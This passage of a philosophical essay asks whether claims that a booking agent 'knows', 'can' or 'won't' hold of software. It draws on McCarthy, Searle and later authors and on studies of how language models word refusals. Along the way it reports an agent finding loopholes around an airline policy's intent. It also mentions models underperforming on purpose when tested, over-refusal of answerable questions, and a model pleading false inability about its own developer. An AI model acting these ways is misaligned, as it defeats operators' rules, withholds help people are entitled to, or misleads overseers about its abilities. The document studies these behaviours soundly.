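This works only if the investigator changes one thing. Suppose she tells a language-model agent, "This customer is allowed to have the seat, so please book it now." If the agent then books, it may be because the rule no longer applies or because the request is clearer. She would do better to delete the rule from the policy and leave the conversation unchanged. As a control, she could delete an unrelated rule, such as one about pets. Because a model's output varies from run to run, one successful booking after the change would prove very little, so she needs many runs of each version. If the agent books 5 times in 100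 with the rule and 90 times in 100 without it, it is declining because of the rule.

Two obstacles at once pose a more serious problem. If the flight is full and a rule also forbids the sale, neither freeing a seat nor lifting the rule will produce a ticket by itself. An investigator who tried all six changes separately would find that none worked, and might wrongly conclude that nothing would make the program sell the ticket. She would then have 15 pairs to try, though she can usually rule out most of them by checking the seats and the connection first. On von Wright's definition, the program doesn't forbear to sell while the flight is full, even if it would refuse as soon as a seat came free.

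Adding a booking step differs from the other changes because it supplies the ability to book. If a programmer inserts the missing line into a program that only prints "I'll book it", the program will sell tickets, but that doesn't show it could have booked the seat before. A pocket calculator would also sell tickets with enough added code and a connection. Giving a language-model agent the turn it missed doesn't add an ability, because the agent already had a booking tool.

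With language models, it is often hard to tell whether training has taught a skill or brought out one that was already there. Codex is a fairly clear case of teaching. A general language model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) solved none of the test problems, while a model of the same size solved 28.8% after training on 100 billion tokens, or pieces, of code. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from an already trained language model sped up learning but didn't improve the final results. A hidden ability to program should have improved them, so it would be wrong to say that the general model could program but wouldn't.

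*More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models*, an online proposal for turning the definition into a regular test, suggests a way to tell refusal from inability. If a model does better after a prompt change that adds no information about the task, and so wouldn't help a human do it better, the model probably had the ability already. Telling an agent the name of the booking command doesn't count as such a change, because a new clerk would need the name too. The proposal also describes the best available evidence of inability, which is that a model still doesn't do something after being trained on a reward for doing it. Even this isn't conclusive, since a model may underperform on purpose when someone is testing it.

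### An agent that found another way

The airline tasks of Yao, Barres and their colleagues are close to a modern version of McCarthy's case. Suppose a traveller with a basic economy ticket to Boston asks the agent for an earlier flight. The written policy forbids the change, but the command to make it would work. An agent that declines is therefore forbearing. It is also refusing, because it is responding to a request and declines because of the policy.

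Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) describes an agent that found a way to help a customer within the rules instead of refusing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* explains that the customer was distressed and needed to reschedule a flight, and that the expected response in the test was a refusal. The model noticed that the policy let any passenger change cabin, even one with a basic economy ticket, so it proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight under the new cabin's rules.

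Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes a fuller account from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the model's safety report. The model also found another route, cancelling the ticket and booking a new one, on the grounds that the policy restricted only modifications. Nobody had told it to look for such routes, and it kept doing so through several stages of training. This behaviour lowered its score because the graders expected an outright refusal.

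When a model looks for a permitted alternative, that is evidence that it wished to help and the rule overrode that wish. Anthropic said that the behaviour also seemed to come from empathy for users in difficult circumstances. This could be tested, because if it's true, the model should search less hard for a customer who wants the same change but is in no trouble. If it searches just as hard, "it tries to satisfy the request within the rules" explains the behaviour equally well and assumes less.

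Anthropic then stated explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This reverses the test in the table. Anthropic reports changing only the policy's wording, which doesn't affect what the booking commands can do. The model had just found two ways to change the flight and now declined to use either, so it was clearly refusing.

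It is less clear that the original score was fair. If the policy allowed an upgrade followed by a change, an agent that told the customer nothing could be done would have misled her and still been marked correct. An airline might object that the restriction exists to protect its higher fares and that a sensible clerk would know this. The model's abilities don't settle this dispute, which is about what the rule meant.

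Researchers were still using these tasks in 2026. AppSci-Bench, for instance, uses them with the original scoring. Unless someone has revised the policy or the expected results, an agent that finds a permitted workaround will fail there too. A low score on the airline tasks could therefore mean either that an agent lacked the skill to follow the policy or that it found a reading the designers had missed.

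### "I can't" for "I won't"

People often say "I can't" when they mean "I won't". A man who says he can't come to dinner on Friday may be free all evening. People do this partly because a refusal can embarrass both sides, and the excuse determines who bears the blame. According to earlier research summarised in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pleading inability puts the fault on the speaker, citing a rule points to an outside authority, and giving a moral reason blames the person who asked. "I can't" is usually the kindest of these to the listener.

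Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train them on answers that people liked. The models probably picked up from this training the habit of saying "can't" when they mean "won't". "Can't" is also ambiguous. It often means "am not allowed to", and an agent with a written policy can reasonably use it that way.

A model may also be mistaken about itself. A language model doesn't normally examine its own parameters before it answers, although McCarthy thought that introspection should be easier for programs than for people, because a program's whole memory is open to inspection. When a model writes that it has no access to a booking system, it may be drawing on text about other systems, even though its own list of tools includes one, much like the program with the out-of-date table of seats. Pointing to the tool is often a good first test.

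To study how models word their refusals, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had another model, GPT-5.5, classify the 3,200 responses. They counted a response as compliance if it provided the requested content, even if the model had first announced a refusal. They classified the remaining responses by the reason the model gave: a lack of ability, a policy, an ethical objection or no reason. Two researchers also classified 77 of the refusals by hand, and GPT-5.5 chose the same reason as they did in 72 of them.

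The models complied with 21% of the requests, 17% fully and 4% in part. Their refusals were generally explicit, and most models mainly gave ethical reasons. This is evidence against the idea that models usually disguise unwillingness as inability. The result may not carry over to bookings, because an agent that declines to change a cheap ticket can cite only the airline's policy, not the obvious moral objection to helping with a crime. The classification also records only the stated reason, so it doesn't show whether a model that pleaded inability was really unable.

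Users don't much like "I can't" either. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 answers from an AI system. Some answers were correct, some were false but plausible, and, depending on the group, some were refusals. Refusals were rare for some groups and frequent for others, and came with or without a reason, such as conflicting information. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable only when they were rare.

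People rated a system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes admitted it couldn't answer than when it never refused. These results suggest that a model trained only on users' satisfaction will learn to give a confident false answer instead of an honest "I can't", which fits Natasha Jaques's explanation of the invented case number. But the participants were rating answers to general-knowledge questions, and a false answer had no practical consequences for them.

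The researchers wrote the refusals to a fixed formula ("I'm unable to answer that question"), so the experiment measures how people react to those words, whatever the reason for the refusal. The experiment didn't compare "I'm unable to" with "I won't", and it would be useful to know which annoys people more.

Even when a model is right to decline, its explanation may be wrong. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that models could answer from a given text, then altered the question or the text, for instance by inserting contradictory figures or removing the name the question asked for. Each model had to answer or choose a code for the reason it couldn't. *RefusalBench* tested more than 30 models, since superseded, on two sets of about 1,500 altered questions each.

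On the set with short texts, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases in which it should have refused, but it identified the right reason just 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. The best model on this set, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time, but this fell to 36.1% when it had to work from several documents. Detecting a problem and identifying it seem to be separate skills. A traveller who reads "I can't book this because the flight is full" may therefore be right to stop waiting for the ticket, even though the flight may still have seats.

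### Ignorance and unwillingness inside a model

If a model's wording is an unreliable guide to whether it can't answer or won't, its internal state might be a better one. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals that come from ignorance with refusals that come from safety rules. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. Each set has a question the model lacks the knowledge to answer, a question it should refuse for safety, and a slightly edited control for each that it should answer. For example, one template asks how to find someone's phone number. The person is fictional or otherwise impossible to look up in the ignorance version, while the safety version asks for a real person's sensitive information.

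The study used three models of seven to nine billion parameters and a version of each trained further to make both kinds of refusal. It recorded each model's internal state at every layer just before the model began to answer, then calculated the average difference between refused questions and their controls. This gave one direction for refusals from ignorance and another for safety refusals. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the two reached 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model.

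The overlap is substantial and may help explain why the two kinds of refusal sound so alike. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them. This is not additional evidence, because it follows from the first figure by geometry, and even two directions at right angles would score 0.71.

They then trained probes to tell refused questions from controls. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, but one trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%. The signals that distinguish the two kinds of refusal appeared mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies whether it can't or won't answer.

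A simpler explanation for part of the asymmetry may be that some safety refusals involve both ignorance and unwillingness. A model that refuses to help find a real person's private number may also not know how to find it, and a probe trained on such refusals would pick up signs of ignorance. Von Wright's definition of forbearance is stricter than the labels here, because a model forbears to give out a number only if it could have given it. To test for unwillingness alone, researchers would need questions that the model declines even though it demonstrably can answer them.

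Son and colleagues also kept only unusually clear cases, the sets of questions on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results may not extend to borderline requests. None of the questions involved a tool. An airline agent that declines to change a ticket has access to a working command and a written rule, so its internal state may differ considerably from that of a model asked for a phone number.

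### "Learned incapacity"

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes one 86-turn conversation with a model. The model analysed outside companies and institutions, including fictional ones. When Lee asked it to do the same for its own developer or that developer's policies, it repeatedly answered that the function wasn't available or that it couldn't judge without internal documents. Lee calls this pattern learned incapacity, by analogy with learned helplessness, in which animals and people may stop trying to escape a bad situation after repeatedly finding that they can't control it.

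Lee presents the work as exploratory and makes no claim about what caused the pattern or how common it is, which a single conversation couldn't establish. Lee also proposes a formula in which refusal becomes more likely as "alignment pressure" exceeds "competence". But Lee infers both quantities from the conversation they are supposed to explain, so the formula redescribes the refusals without predicting any.

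If the description is accurate, the "incapacity" looks more like a learned refusal, as defined above, that the model words as an inability. A model that can assess one company from public information can presumably assess another, and the complaint about internal documents would apply equally to all of them. Someone could test whether the developer's name causes the refusal by giving the model the same facts twice, once under that name and once under an invented one, and seeing whether it analyses only the second.

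## Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning when used of software

An engineer who has run all these tests might report that the program knew what the traveller wanted and could have booked the seat, but wouldn't. A philosopher could accept her data and still reject her report, because people developed words like "knew", "could" and "wouldn't" to talk about each other. There are three main positions on what these words mean when applied to software.

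On the literal reading, "it knows" means the same thing when said of a program as when said of a clerk, and is true or false in the same way. Two people who read it literally can still disagree about whether programs know a great deal or have never known anything. On the fictional reading, the speaker talks as if the program were a clerk because doing so is convenient. On the revised reading, "knows" has a technical sense, as "work" has in physics, where holding a heavy suitcase still does not count as work.

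The readings differ most over the rule and the empty promise, taking the empty promise to come from a conventional program that prints "I'll book it" and has no booking call:

| Reading | "It won't", when a rule forbids the sale | "It promised, and it won't", when the promise is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | True if the program itself declines because of the rule, and if programs can want anything | False, because the program can't book, and perhaps it can't promise either |
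| Fictional | A useful story about a clerk who sticks to the rules, since it suggests asking what the rules do allow | A harmful story about a clerk who lied or forgot, since it suggests arguing or reminding |
| Revised | True if the program would sell once someone deleted the rule from its instructions | False, because no new instruction would produce a booking; "promised" means only that it printed the words |

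### Searle's objection to the thermostat

The philosopher John Searle, who set out the conditions for a sincere promise, took the words literally and thought they were false of every program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), he attacked McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory on which thermostats have beliefs loses the distinction it was meant to explain. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes a later passage in which Searle says he admires McCarthy's courage and once asked him what his thermostat believed. McCarthy listed the three beliefs about the room. Akman (2003), in *Reading McDermott*, suspects that McCarthy was partly joking, but McCarthy defended the same three beliefs in print.

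McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy, 1980) that people should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what they know about it. For example, one might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. He said he had never claimed that all machinery has beliefs, and named telephones, light switches and calculators as machines he didn't mean.

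The example is less decisive than he suggests, because "heat the thermostat and the furnace goes off" is shorter than the mental description and equally true. But from the mental description, the child also learns why the trick works and that the room will stay cold, and a child who understands it could work out what an ice cube would do.

In his answer, McCarthy accepts part of Searle's charge. If thermostats have beliefs, "belief" no longer distinguishes minds from everything else, though it still distinguishes a thermostat from a light switch, and a thermostat that reads "too hot" from one that reads "too cold". It is debatable whether the word must also distinguish minds. "Memory" once applied only to creatures with minds, and few people now think that "computer memory" is a figure of speech or a reason to doubt that they have memories themselves.

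A related objection is that the words become too loose to be useful in science. McCarthy conceded that belief is an approximate notion. He thought one could probably make a child's decision to ascribe a belief depend on a recent event that everyone, including the child, would later call irrelevant. But he denied that this makes belief subjective, because people's different rules for ascribing it share features that a definition can set conditions on. He also thought it was still silly to hit a computer terminal and shout that it hates you. The traveller can work out what to try next from "it won't sell me this fare because of the rule", whereas "it hates me" only expresses annoyance.

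### Whether the argument reaches "can"

Searle's main argument is a thought experiment in which he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that they read as answers, as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

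Many researchers replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still understand nothing. McCarthy called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". Without that proviso, the reply just asserts what Searle denies. For a booking program, the natural conditions to add are that it distinguishes one request from another and can use the difference.

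Searle also treats talk of a machine's abilities as metaphorical. He thinks people say that an adding machine "knows how" to add, or "is able" to, because tools are extensions of human purposes. This is plausible for "knows how" but much less so for "is able", since a river is able to carry a log to the sea whether or not anyone attributes a purpose to it.

Searle's Chinese room shows the difference between knowing and being able. Suppose the rules also tell the man which keys to press on a terminal that reserves seats. He receives a slip with a request in Chinese for a seat to Boston, looks up the symbols and presses the keys, and the terminal prints a ticket. He doesn't know that anybody wants to go to Boston, but he can supply the ticket by position, because a sequence of his keystrokes produces it. He also reliably supplies one when he tries to follow the rules. Searle's story depends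 on an ability like this, because if the man couldn't produce good answers, nobody would be tempted to think he understood the questions.

Suppose the rules lead him to send back the Chinese for "We can't sell that fare". He hasn't refused the traveller, because he has no idea that anyone asked for anything. If he threw down his pencil, he would be refusing to follow the rules, not to sell a seat. If Searle is right, "knows" and "won't" are both false of the program, but "can" may still be true. "Can" also has a narrower sense, in which a man can't dial the President's number if he doesn't know it. In that sense, being able to book this seat depends on deciding to book it, so a program that decides nothing can't do it.

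### Names, and what lies behind them

Even if programs can know things, it can be a mistake to say literally that a particular program does. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against naming parts of their programs after the faculties they hoped to produce. A researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND, he argued, may mislead many people, including himself. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implemented part of understanding.

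A programmer might similarly give the name MAKE_PROMISE to a routine that prints "I'll book it". If she renames it G0034, a reader of the code sees only a line that prints three words. A routine called CHECK_FARE_RULES would still be recognisable after renaming, because it compares the fare with a list and stops the sale. This renaming test needs care with a language-model agent, which reads the names of its tools and may behave differently if they change. But the warning about names also applies to people who study such models. Someone who labels a pattern of numbers inside a model "the refusal direction" still has to show that it does what the label suggests.

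McDermott's 2001 book *Mind and Mechanism* argues, as Akman explains, that people have minds because their brains are biological computers, so McDermott wasn't denying that machines could have minds.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gave a similar warning in "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022). According to Shanahan, a model asked who first walked on the Moon is really answering the question of which words are likely to come next, given the text it learned from. He accepts "the model knows" as shorthand and objects only when people forget that it is. He argues that belief in the full sense requires some way of telling true from false, and that a model on its own can't check its words against anything outside them.

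On this criterion, a booking agent is a better candidate for knowledge than the bare model inside it. If the agent searches a database for seats, finds that the flight is full and changes its answer, it has checked what it said against an outside source. It would then have a stronger claim to know about the flight than about something it hasn't checked, such as the Moon.

### From answering to wanting

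Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also read the words literally, but they think that most of them are true. They argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with human beings, and they start from the observation that it understands questions and answers them. The rest follows in steps:

1. Anything that reliably answers a range of questions on a topic knows things about it.
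2. Anything that knows something also believes it.
3. Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
4. Anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out.

Cappelen and Dever treat each step as strong evidence, not a definition. Someone who finds Jones holding a knife over a corpse can reasonably suspect him, although he could conceivably be innocent. In the same way, they think Searle's room shows only that good answers could come from something that understands nothing, which everyone already knew.

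A critic might accept that a language model has beliefs but object that it can't want anything, because wanting requires pleasure and the model feels none. Defenders of the view that models want things reply that a man can want to run another 50-kilometre race without taking any pleasure in having run it. They add that if wanting does require pleasure, the evidence that models want things is also evidence that they feel pleasure. This second reply is much bolder, since a reader who is surer that chatbots feel nothing than that they want things will conclude instead that they don't want things.

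The whole argument depends on its opening observation, and the defence of that observation is a claim that people are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate well over 99%. People hardly ever take a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that gave canned replies, fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to it protested "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

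The best objection is that people built this record when nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Training on human writing and human ratings leads language models to produce the signs of a mind that people respond to, whether or not a mind is present. A bank clerk who spots 99% of ordinary forgeries may do much worse against a forger who has practised on her. Cappelen and Dever consider whether people detect human beings and then infer that they have minds, and reply that readers readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This is a good reason to think that people don't rely on the body when they attribute minds, but those creatures may still persuade readers by how they talk.

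They also offer what they call a toy model of belief formation, in which a language model believes something because it is inclined to say it. This has the odd result that the model Gekhman and colleagues asked about the Volvo bus believed that BMW made it, even though its internal state ranked the correct answers higher. Likewise, an agent inclined to write "your reservation has been updated" would believe it, so if there was no update, the agent would be mistaken rather than lying. That may often be the right description. But rewording the question can change what a model is inclined to say, and McCarthy wanted beliefs to be more stable than that.

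Even if the whole argument succeeds, it does not settle the traveller's complaint. "I'll book it" would be evidence that the program intended to book the ticket, but the missing ticket would be evidence against that. She would still have to find out whether there was a seat and whether the program had tried to reserve it.

### The chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, accepts about half of this. He wants to be as generous as possible to language models, so he uses Dennett's approach, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then answered correctly that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that an admirer who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted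 these answers without assuming that ChatGPT believed Balzac married in Berdychiv. By the same reasoning, it has millions of other beliefs.

Frankish allows a chatbot only one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative person would, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Similarly, a chess computer makes its moves because it "wants" to play chess, and we can say this without supposing that it enjoys the game. On Frankish's view, a chatbot doesn't inform, advise, warn, apologise or promise, because it has no needs that these acts would serve. Its saying "I'll book it" would therefore be a good move in the game but not a promise. He concludes that chatbots are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and almost no desires.

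This account fits an empty promise very well. The words suit the conversation, but no action follows because the game consists only of words. In the rule variant, a chatbot knows what the traveller wants and what the rule forbids, and it declines because that move fits its instructions. It has no wish to help that the rule could override.

Frankish's conclusion depends on the premise that the system only produces text. He admits that if we looked only at what people say, we might not need to credit them with any desire beyond playing the chat game either. We ascribe more desires to people because their talk is connected to so much else that they do. A booking agent's talk is also connected to actions, since some of what it writes reserves seats and charges cards. If the agent searches, tries again after an error and finds a permitted route around a rule, we can predict more of its behaviour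 by ascribing to it the goal of getting the traveller a seat than by ascribing only the chat game.

A defender could enlarge the game to include bookings. But Frankish already lets a system have further desires that serve its main one, and he is willing to ask whether a chess computer wants to capture a bishop. A program playing the enlarged game could then want to book a seat in the same way. It might have no deeper reason, but McCarthy's "won't" doesn't require one.

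### What ordinary speakers will stand by

On the fictional reading, all these philosophers take a figure of speech too seriously. Cappelen and Dever reply that speakers readily take back a figure of speech when challenged. Someone who says his refrigerator is angry with him will admit he only means the ice machine keeps turning off. But if a traveller says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London, she will stand by it and describe the directions. People can also say "Simon and ChatGPT both answered", which would be strange if the verb were literal for one and figurative for the other.

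They make a similar case against the philosopher Fintan Mallory, who suggested in 2023 that people who talk to chatbots are playing make-believe, with the text as a prop. Children who use a leaf as a teacup know they are pretending, can stop, and can decide that the leaf is now a boat, but chatbot users do none of this.

Shanahan and colleagues (2023) instead attribute the make-believe to the machine, describing a chatbot as playing a character. Cappelen and Dever object that playing a part takes at least as much of a mind as answering a question, since an actor needs a plan and beliefs about the character. This is true of actors, but a player piano reproduces a pianist's performance without planning to impersonate anyone. The role-play account has more trouble with agents that use tools, because an agent that merely plays a booking clerk still charges the traveller's card as a real clerk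 would.

When challenged, people would probably defend some of the three words in McCarthy's complaint more readily than others. A traveller who says that the program can book the seat will most likely stand by it. If she says that it wants her to pay more, she may well say instead that the airline wants this. But this is a guess, and the refrigerator and Heathrow exchanges are also examples that philosophers made up.

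Experiments give some support to the guess. For "Dimensions of Mind Perception" (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner collected 2,399 online surveys, each asking people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a man and a sociable robot, on one of 18 mental capacities. The answers varied along two main dimensions, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience, which included hunger, pain and desire, accounted for 88% of the variance, and agency, which included memory, planning and thought, accounted for 8%. People gave the robot a moderate amount of agency and almost no experience, so they seem to have been more willing to say that it could think and remember than that it desired anything. But "desire" may have suggested longing, and people might have been more willing to say that the robot had a goal. The survey also predates chatbots that can hold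 a conversation.

Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) found a similar division with a language model. They had 410 people rate its mental states and then make decisions with its advice. Those who credited it with more intelligence were more likely to take the advice, while those who credited it with more experience were, if anything, less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that a belief about the model's mind made anyone trust it.

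The nearest evidence on broken promises comes from robots that cheat. In an experiment by Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues (2015), 83 people played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that sometimes changed its gesture after seeing theirs. When the change turned the robot's loss into a win, players were far more likely to protest, and they rated the robot as less fair and less honest. When the robot changed its gesture to lose or tie, they were less likely to report the change at all. The movement was the same each time, so the players were reacting to being cheated. In "Can a Robot Lie?" (2021), Markus Kneer found that people ascribed an intention to deceive to a robot in a story about as readily as to a human.

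So a machine that harms someone by breaking a rule probably does seem more like an agent to that person. This is a reason to discount the traveller's first impression, since she is left without a ticket whether the program refused or its connection was cut. None of these experiments compared a refusal with a breakdown. A study comparing them would need to vary why the ticket was missing and ask people separately what the program knew, could do and wanted.

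### The price of a technical sense

The remaining option is to give the words new definitions. Frasca-Spada, in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, describes AI researchers doing this, often in passing. "Belief" becomes a model of the environment, and "intelligence" becomes the ability to act so as to achieve goals. She likes that the second definition is broad enough to include the ways animals and plants adapt. But it also has unexpected results. Moths that eat holes in a Kashmiri embroidery would presumably count as intelligent, and it is less clear that the people who made it would. An AI agent got a huge score in the old computer game Q*bert by exploiting a flaw in its code. This is plainly intelligent by the new definition, though to Frasca-Spada it looks like a mindless caricature of intelligence.

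In the reservation case, the revised reading lets an engineer test every word, using the accounts of knowing, ability and refusal above. But it can mislead other people who hear the words. From "the clerk won't sell me the seat", a listener gathers that persuasion might work, that the clerk has reasons she could give, and that she may deserve some blame. If the clerk is a program applying a written rule, persuasion may or may not work, the reasons are the airline's, and blaming the program achieves nothing. Frasca-Spada thinks such shifts of meaning cause some of the confusion in public debate about AI.

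The new definition may change "wants" more than any other word. Akman quotes McDermott as saying that people will take robots' tastes seriously only if nobody can change them "by adjusting a few lines of code". An airline can reverse its agent's preference for expensive fares by editing one sentence of the agent's instructions. In the technical sense, the agent wanted to sell the expensive seat before the edit and doesn't want to afterwards, and both statements are useful to an engineer. Few people would say that a clerk wanted something if her employer could remove the want that quickly.

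### A separate verdict on each word

Searle, Cappelen and Dever all give general answers about minds, but McCarthy's sentence makes three claims, and some can be true while others are false. If Cappelen and Dever are right and the program has a mind like a person's, "it can" is still false when the flight is full, as it would be of even the best clerk. "It knows" is false if the program took the traveller to want a cheaper fare, as it would be of a clerk who misheard. If Searle is right and the program has no mind, "it can" may still be true, and the traveller has reason to find out, because somebody else might be able to make the program book the seat. On Frankish's account, a chatbot may know exactly which seat the traveller wants and have no wish to get it for her.

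The word "it" is also ambiguous. Frankish asks in a note whether a claim about a language model concerns the model in general, one copy running on a server, or the short-lived activity of that copy in a single conversation. A claim that is true of one may not be true of the others. If the traveller opens a new conversation the next morning, the same model answers with the same tools and can book the seat as well as it could the day before. But it doesn't know that she ever asked unless the airline has saved the old conversation for it to read.
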